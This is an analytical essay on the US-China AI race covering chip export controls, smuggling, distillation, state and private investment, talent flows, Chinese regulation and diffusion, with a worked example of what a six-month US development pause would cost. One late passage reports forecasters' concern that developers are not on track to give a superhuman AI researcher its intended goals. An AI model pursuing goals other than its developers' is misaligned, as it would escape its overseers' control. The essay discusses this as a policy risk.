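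The US has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it has tightened and loosened the limits several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits, and three months later it allowed sales again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Since January 2026 US officials have considered applications to export the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case. They approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to work faster.

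This time the Chinese government restricted imports of H200 chips, to reduce dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. It also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The two governments had still not settled their dispute over AI chips when Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

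The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong would provide almost as much compute as Huawei's 2027 Ascend production at the low estimate of 1.2 million chips. The Ascend chips would equal 720,000 H100s if they perform like the 910C, and an H200 is at least as fast as an H100. China's shortage is therefore partly its government's choice, and Beijing could ease it quickly by letting the stored chips in.

The United States, meanwhile, tightened its rules on renting computing power. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, wherever the data centre is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting round existing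 restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

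Insikt Group also judged that export controls had "almost certainly" led Beijing to spend more on chips. China's main semiconductor fund, the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. The increases fit this judgement. But the first round came before the US began restricting EUV sales in 2018, so China would have subsidised the industry anyway, and it is uncertain how much the controls added.

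Export controls could also slow China more than they do now. In August 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted chipmaking tools in China. SMIC depends heavily on foreign tools, which would gradually fail without spare parts and maintenance. The bill could therefore threaten the 7nm production that China already has, although Beijing could retaliate by withholding tungsten, magnets and other materials that toolmakers need.

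### Smuggling and distillation

Some chips reach China despite the controls. Insikt Group cited reports of at least eight networks smuggling H100s, and a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek had access to 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, which the US had also banned from sale to China. Those 20,000 chips matter a great deal to one developer but are less than half a percent of China's estimated total. Companies also stocked up legally before restrictions began. China accounted for as much as 49% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were buying DUV machines.

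Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is another way to get round a lack of compute, because the company with the stronger model has already paid for the most expensive training. Microsoft and OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has also openly used R1's answers to improve smaller versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation is common, and the dispute is over using it on a competitor's model without permission. By August 2026 the US government was considering penalties for distillation on an industrial scale.

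A developer that relies on distillation needs someone else to build a better model first. It can follow closely, which may help explain how Chinese models stayed within months of American ones with a fraction of the compute, but it would have trouble taking a lasting lead. Heavy reliance on distillation would therefore support Insikt Group's forecast. DeepSeek researchers estimated that their lag could reach nine months without distillation, which suggests that it matters, but not that Chinese developers depend on it entirely.

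### Government money and private money

Insikt Group saw government guidance funds as China's clearest advantage in funding. Its estimate of their investment comes from a working paper by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, which found that the funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Most of the deals came after 2012, so Insikt Group divided the whole sum by the 11 years from 2013 to 2023 and got $16.7 billion a year. Other reasonable choices give quite different results.

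| Total invested | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| $184 billion | 2013 to 2023 (11 years) | $16.7 billion |
| $184 billion | 2000 to 2023 (24 years) | $7.7 billion |
| $209.8 billion | Ten years to mid-2023 | $21.0 billion |

The $209.8 billion figure is a second total from the same NBER paper, and Insikt Group could not explain why it differed from the first. The 24-year average is the least useful for judging recent spending, because it includes many years with few deals. The $16.7 billion average is a little high for 2013 to 2023, because some of the money came before 2013.

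The definition of an AI company matters more than the choice of years. The NBER researchers searched companies' registered descriptions of their business for keywords that included "machine learning" but also "data science", "image processing" and "robotics". A factory-equipment maker that mentions robotics could count in full, even if AI is a small part of what it does. A Georgetown University database of private investment covers only 2,100 Chinese AI companies. If guidance funds had invested the same amount in each company, those 2,100 would account for about $3.7 billion a year. The true figure is probably higher, because companies that specialise in AI may attract larger investments.

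China's funding announcements of early 2025 need similar care. Bank of China promised the AI industry at least a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but Insikt Group warned that much of this might be existing investment under a new name. A new national guidance fund aims to raise another trillion yuan, or about $7 billion a year over its 20-year life, to be split among AI, quantum science, energy and other fields.

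Insikt Group cited a projection of more than $320 billion in AI capital expenditure by American companies in 2025, about 19 times the guidance-fund estimate. But capital expenditure goes mostly to buildings and equipment, while guidance funds buy stakes in companies. The ten-to-one ratio for data centres in 2025 is a fairer comparison because it measures the same thing in both countries.

Chinese companies are now investing more too. Alibaba's investment rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT. The new total is about $17 billion at Insikt Group's exchange rate, so Alibaba alone invested roughly as much in a year as all the guidance funds in the NBER-based estimate. Tencent nearly tripled its investment in the second quarter, to 53 billion yuan. But American companies have about five times as much compute as Chinese companies, and if they keep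 spending ten times as much, their lead in compute will probably grow, as Insikt Group expected.

### Where AI researchers train and work

Insikt Group expected the American lead in talent to shrink, and its best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. From 2021 to 2024 the conference accepted an estimated 7,479 papers from American institutions and just over 3,700 from Chinese ones. The annual Chinese count rose 3.77-fold over the period. If it grew at a steady rate, it went from about 420 papers in 2021 to 1,600 in 2024, compared with an American average of about 1,870 a year. American numbers may have risen too, but the two-to-one lead over the four years probably overstates the lead in 2024.

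Conference papers are an imperfect measure of talent. Companies often keep their most valuable findings secret, and American and Chinese researchers frequently write papers together. Work at Microsoft Research Asia is also hard to credit to one country, because the lab belongs to an American company but shared a 2024 NeurIPS award with Chinese universities.

A study from Stanford University's Hoover Institution found that 111 of DeepSeek's 201 researchers, or 55%, had trained and worked only at Chinese institutions. The researcher Ryan Allen found that 29 of 31 core contributors had earned both their undergraduate and graduate degrees in China. The second share is higher partly because Allen counted only degrees, while the Hoover study also counted jobs and other affiliations abroad. Both studies show that a Chinese company can build a frontier model with mostly home-trained staff, though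 DeepSeek may not be typical.

The US, by contrast, depends heavily on people from abroad. In 2021 students on temporary visas earned 59% of its doctorates in computer and information sciences. According to the think tank MacroPolo's data on the 2022 NeurIPS conference, many of the top Chinese researchers who came for graduate school stayed to work, but China had become better at keeping its own top researchers since 2019. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell from about 370,000 in 2019 to 277,000 in the 2023–2024 academic year. However, China doesn't gain everyone the US loses. Another NBER working paper found that Chinese scientists and engineers who turned away from the US were moving to other English-speaking countries.

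## What the forecast can support in arguments about an AI race

The United States led China in chips, private money and talent in 2025, and its best models were a few months ahead. Some people think a lead like this is too short for American companies to slow down at all, while others think it will last long enough for them to use part of it to work on safety. Recorded Future's forecast does little to support either view, because it assumes that the US keeps up its pace. If American companies paused, the 20 to 45% range would no longer apply.

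### The missile gap and the race to AGI

Insikt Group thought the missile gap was a better comparison for early 2025 than Sputnik, for two reasons. Sputnik was a single feat of engineering, while missile production depended on a country's capacity for mass production, much as the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it. American leaders also lacked reliable data on Soviet missiles until satellite images provided it in 1961. Insikt Group quoted President Lyndon Johnson, who admitted in 1967, "We were harboring fears we didn't need to harbor."

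The comparison with the missile gap is a good argument for measuring carefully before acting, but it doesn't show that the fears of 2025 were excessive. American officials in the 1950s couldn't inspect Soviet missiles, whereas anyone can download R1 and test it. Today the data are poor on unreleased models and on how much factories and ministries use the released ones, and better data could make China look stronger or weaker.

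Insikt Group doubted that the panic was justified, but it assumed that the two countries were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most human tasks better than people do. It expected the winner to gain great economic and geopolitical power. The two countries may not have the same goal, however. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that the Chinese term usually translated as AGI refers to broadly capable systems, which need not match human intelligence. Chinese policy ties these systems to aims such as higher factory productivity.

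Insikt Group also predicted that the US government and AI companies would use Chinese competition to justify deregulation. A version of this argument appeared in autumn 2026, when opponents of a voluntary slowdown in AI development feared that it would help China. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, describes AI Force, a new agency that Donald Trump announced that September, as a response to industry leaders who wanted to slow development. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, makes a milder case, recommending regulation that supports innovation as a way to keep the American lead.

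Competition from China has probably made the US more willing to accept the risks of open models. In July 2025 the government's AI Action Plan treated open models as a strategic asset, and in August OpenAI released open-weight models, its first in nearly six years. Stanford researchers quoted in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attribute the change to DeepSeek and other Chinese developers.

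### What a pause would cost

Suppose every American company stops improving its models for six months. For simplicity, suppose also that both countries normally advance at the same speed, and that the lead is measured in months of normal progress.

In the first case, the Chinese rival's speed doesn't depend on what American companies do, so it gains six months during the pause. If it started three months behind, it finishes three months ahead. If it started nine months behind, it is still three months behind. After the pause, the gap stays the same because both countries are again moving at the same speed.

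A rival that can only copy, and that always takes three months to reproduce an American advance, would draw level halfway through the pause and then have nothing left to copy. When American companies started again, they would pull ahead and regain their old lead within three months. A rival that takes nine months to copy would be three months behind when the pause ended, and would be the full nine months behind again after another nine months.

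| Lag before the pause | Type of rival | US lead when the pause ends | US lead a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Independent | −3 months | −3 months |
| 3 months | Copies only | 0 | 3 months |
| 9 months | Independent | 3 months | 3 months |
| 9 months | Copies only | 3 months | 9 months |

The length of the lag largely determines who is ahead when the pause ends, but whether the loss is permanent depends on whether Chinese developers can advance without American models to learn from. People who say that a three-month lead leaves no room for a pause assume that they can, while people who say that a pause would do little long-term harm assume that they can't.

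The truth is probably in between. A rival that starts three months behind and moves at half speed once it has nothing to copy would be a month and a half ahead at the end of the pause. The DeepSeek researchers' nine-month estimate also suggests partial dependence on copying. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, attributes the small gap to Chinese talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, American companies would eventually regain much of the lead they gave up.

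The example leaves out some things that could matter a great deal. American companies might keep buying chips during a pause and advance faster afterwards. If China paused too, the lag would stay the same with either type of rival, but each government would need a way to check that the other had stopped.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how dangerous Chinese systems are. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends judging them by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are (CNAS 2026). A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous even if a better American model exists.

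### Whether 2030 is still the right horizon

Insikt Group took its forecast's end year, 2030, from China's 2017 plan. It also cited experts' estimates that the race to AGI would end within five to ten years of May 2025, or between 2030 and 2035. The forecast therefore stopped about when these experts expected the most important developments to begin.

Some forecasters now expect them much sooner. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at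 virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the study and found that Anthropic's combined test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before that. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure.

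Both inputs are uncertain. METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. With the same 80% share, AI would make progress between 1.1 and 2.5 times as fast. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its study omits the evidence for this.

The AI Futures Project's views have moved quickly too. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A speed-up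 that large by then had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive model, so further revisions are likely, possibly in the other direction.

If these forecasters are right, the lead in 2027 matters more than the lead in 2030. A three-month lead would also matter more than it does now, because at 1.7 times the old speed, a company would make about five months' worth of progress in three months. Insikt Group expected the gap between the two countries to narrow, but an American company that automated its research first might pull away from its Chinese rivals. However, Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps the model itself. China would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

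They don't conclude that the US should race. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals its developers intend.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts the short timelines. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding recalls hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away, and argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. One of Ding's examples is a team of three OpenAI engineers that built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". A whole economy would need much longer to adjust.

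Ding wrote this before METR published its estimates, which are evidence against Ding's doubts about the technology. They are weaker evidence against the argument about adoption, since hospitals and armies may be slow to change even if AI research is fast. The forecast is for 2030, which is too late for the AI Futures Project's question and probably too early for Ding's.

### Whether regulation slows Chinese developers

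Insikt Group judged that Chinese rules probably slow developers who want to offer products to the public. These developers have to register twice. The first registration, called algorithm filing, applies to most types of algorithm and is probably a formality. The second applies to generative AI services and includes two levels of direct government testing. It can take months or longer, and developers have to make changes before officials approve the product. By January 2025, 302 services had completed the process.

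Developers must ensure that their products uphold "core socialist values", and they are responsible for their models' output. A draft national standard recommends rejecting a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". But the government left some room for research by limiting the final 2023 rules to services for the public, after an early draft had covered the research and development of generative AI.

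A delay of several months would matter when the lag is only about three months. But Insikt Group's chapter on regulation doesn't name a model that the regulatory tests delayed, and its main evidence that the rules reduce quality comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2. DeepSeek removed contentious material from V2's training data and found that the model did slightly worse on benchmarks tied to particular regional cultures. Its example was a set of moral questions that it associated mainly with American values, from the general-knowledge test MMLU. On most benchmarks, V2 matched or beat competitors such as Mixtral.

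This is weak evidence for a general loss of ability. In the passage Insikt Group quoted, DeepSeek compared V2 with other companies' models, not with an unfiltered version of V2, so something other than the filtering may explain the lower score. DeepSeek also said it filtered the data to avoid bias, and didn't mention regulation. A model that does badly on American moral questions may still be excellent at programming.

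Other companies seem to deal with censorship later. An employee of a Beijing start-up told the *Financial Times* that its underlying model was "very, very uninhibited", so filtering was essential before release. Some developers add a separate layer that replaces sensitive answers with refusals. These examples support Insikt Group's other judgement, that the rules are unlikely to hold back frontier research.

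The US had no comprehensive federal AI law in May 2025. Trump had repealed Joe Biden's order on AI safety, and California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing. Chinese rules are largely about content, so opponents of new American rules who point to China as a warning would have little evidence about the burden of, say, testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Chinese companies also stayed within months of the leaders under these rules, although they might have come closer without them.

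### Patents, downloads and diffusion

If diffusion determines which country benefits most from AI, as Insikt Group believed, a government might gain more by helping hospitals and factories use AI than by defending a three-month lead in models. It is much less clear which country is ahead in diffusion.

Recorded Future relied mainly on patents. Of the 20 largest holders of generative AI patents from 2014 to 2023, 13 were Chinese organisations and only four were American. Chinese AI patent applications grew by an average of 43% a year after the 2017 plan, a rate that would multiply them more than eightfold in six years. Insikt Group wrote in one passage that patents probably indicated a Chinese lead in diffusion, and in another that the overall leader was unclear.

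The second statement is safer. A patent's owner may never use the invention, and a company that uses AI every day may have nothing to patent. A ranking of the largest patent holders also leaves out most of the small businesses that a technology has to reach. Patent quality is another problem, though it seems to be improving, since China's patent grant ratio rose from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2023.

Ding's research suggests a US advantage. Using broad indicators up to 2020, Ding found that China was consistently better at innovation than at adopting new technologies, despite successes such as mobile payments and high-speed rail. In ChinAI, Ding adds that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which matters because many companies get AI through the cloud. However, businesses can run open-weight models on their own computers, so cloud use may understate Chinese AI adoption.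 The indicators also predate ChatGPT.

Newer figures on open-weight models look much better for China. By March 2026, developers had published over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, more than of any other model family, according to Luong. The Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder found that 63% of new fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further, were built on Chinese models. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts the Chinese share of "global AI workloads" at 30% by the end of 2025, up from 1% a year earlier.

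The 30% figure seems too high for all AI use, given how many people use ChatGPT and other American services, so it may describe a narrower market. Counts of downloads and modified versions show which models developers like to build with, but they treat an abandoned experiment the same as a product with a million users. Anthropic reports that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier models.

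All three figures also measure the spread of Chinese models rather than the spread of AI within China. If a German factory runs Qwen, German productivity rises. China earns little from the free download, though it may gain influence over technical standards, as Luong argues.

### One race or several

Anthropic wants the US to lengthen its lead. In its preferred scenario for 2028, the government has tightened export controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China puts them to use more effectively. Anthropic argues that a race this close would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

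By the arithmetic above, a 12-month lead would leave six months after a six-month pause, even with an independent rival. But a longer lead makes AI safer only if American companies and officials are willing to give up some of it, and Anthropic's proposals are mostly about how to get the lead. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

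Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, and expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation with China on safety. Other critics object to racing itself. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prospect of a decisive military advantage, the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, also makes the race self-defeating, because it raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) questions whether China is in such a race at all and warns about the effects of claiming that it is.

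Anthropic thinks a large lead would give the US its best chance of a productive agreement with Beijing, whereas these critics think pursuing the lead makes agreement harder. Insikt Group's forecast is compatible with both views because it concerns who will probably be ahead, not how either government would respond.

There may also be more than one race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because of Beijing's priorities and constraints on their industry. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Ryan Hass, Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman discussed why the two countries have chosen different strategies.

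Luong explains how a different strategy could succeed. In what Luong calls the digital loop, cheap open models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. In the physical loop, Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots use AI and produce data that developers can use to improve it. US export controls mainly affect the digital loop, because they restrict the chips that developers need to train frontier models. A factory that runs a small open model can keep collecting data without the best chips.

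The physical loop could give China a lasting advantage in robotics and manufacturing. But data from a welding robot may not help a model write software or do research, so China could lead in those industries and still trail in frontier models. Goujon and colleagues are also wary of American confidence, arguing that the West can keep its edge only if allied countries pool their demand and production.

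Recorded Future's own description of the contest has shifted toward diffusion. *2026 State of Security*, published in February 2026, said that the US led AI development and that China was competing closely but seemed more interested in spreading its models than in having the most capable ones. It suggested that building Chinese models into the world's software might be a "more scalable" path to dominance.

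Later in the year, Recorded Future's *Mines, Minds, and Machines* divided AI into five layers. It put China ahead in energy and applications and the US ahead in chips and models, and called the lead in data centres contested. In May 2025 Insikt Group had been unable to name a leader in diffusion. The 2026 evidence on applications was mostly about robots and again included patents. Chinese organisations filed 5,688 patents for humanoid robots between 2020 and 2025, compared with 1,483 in the US. Neither publication updated the probability for 2030. People can now cite Recorded Future for a Chinese lead in applications or an American lead in models.
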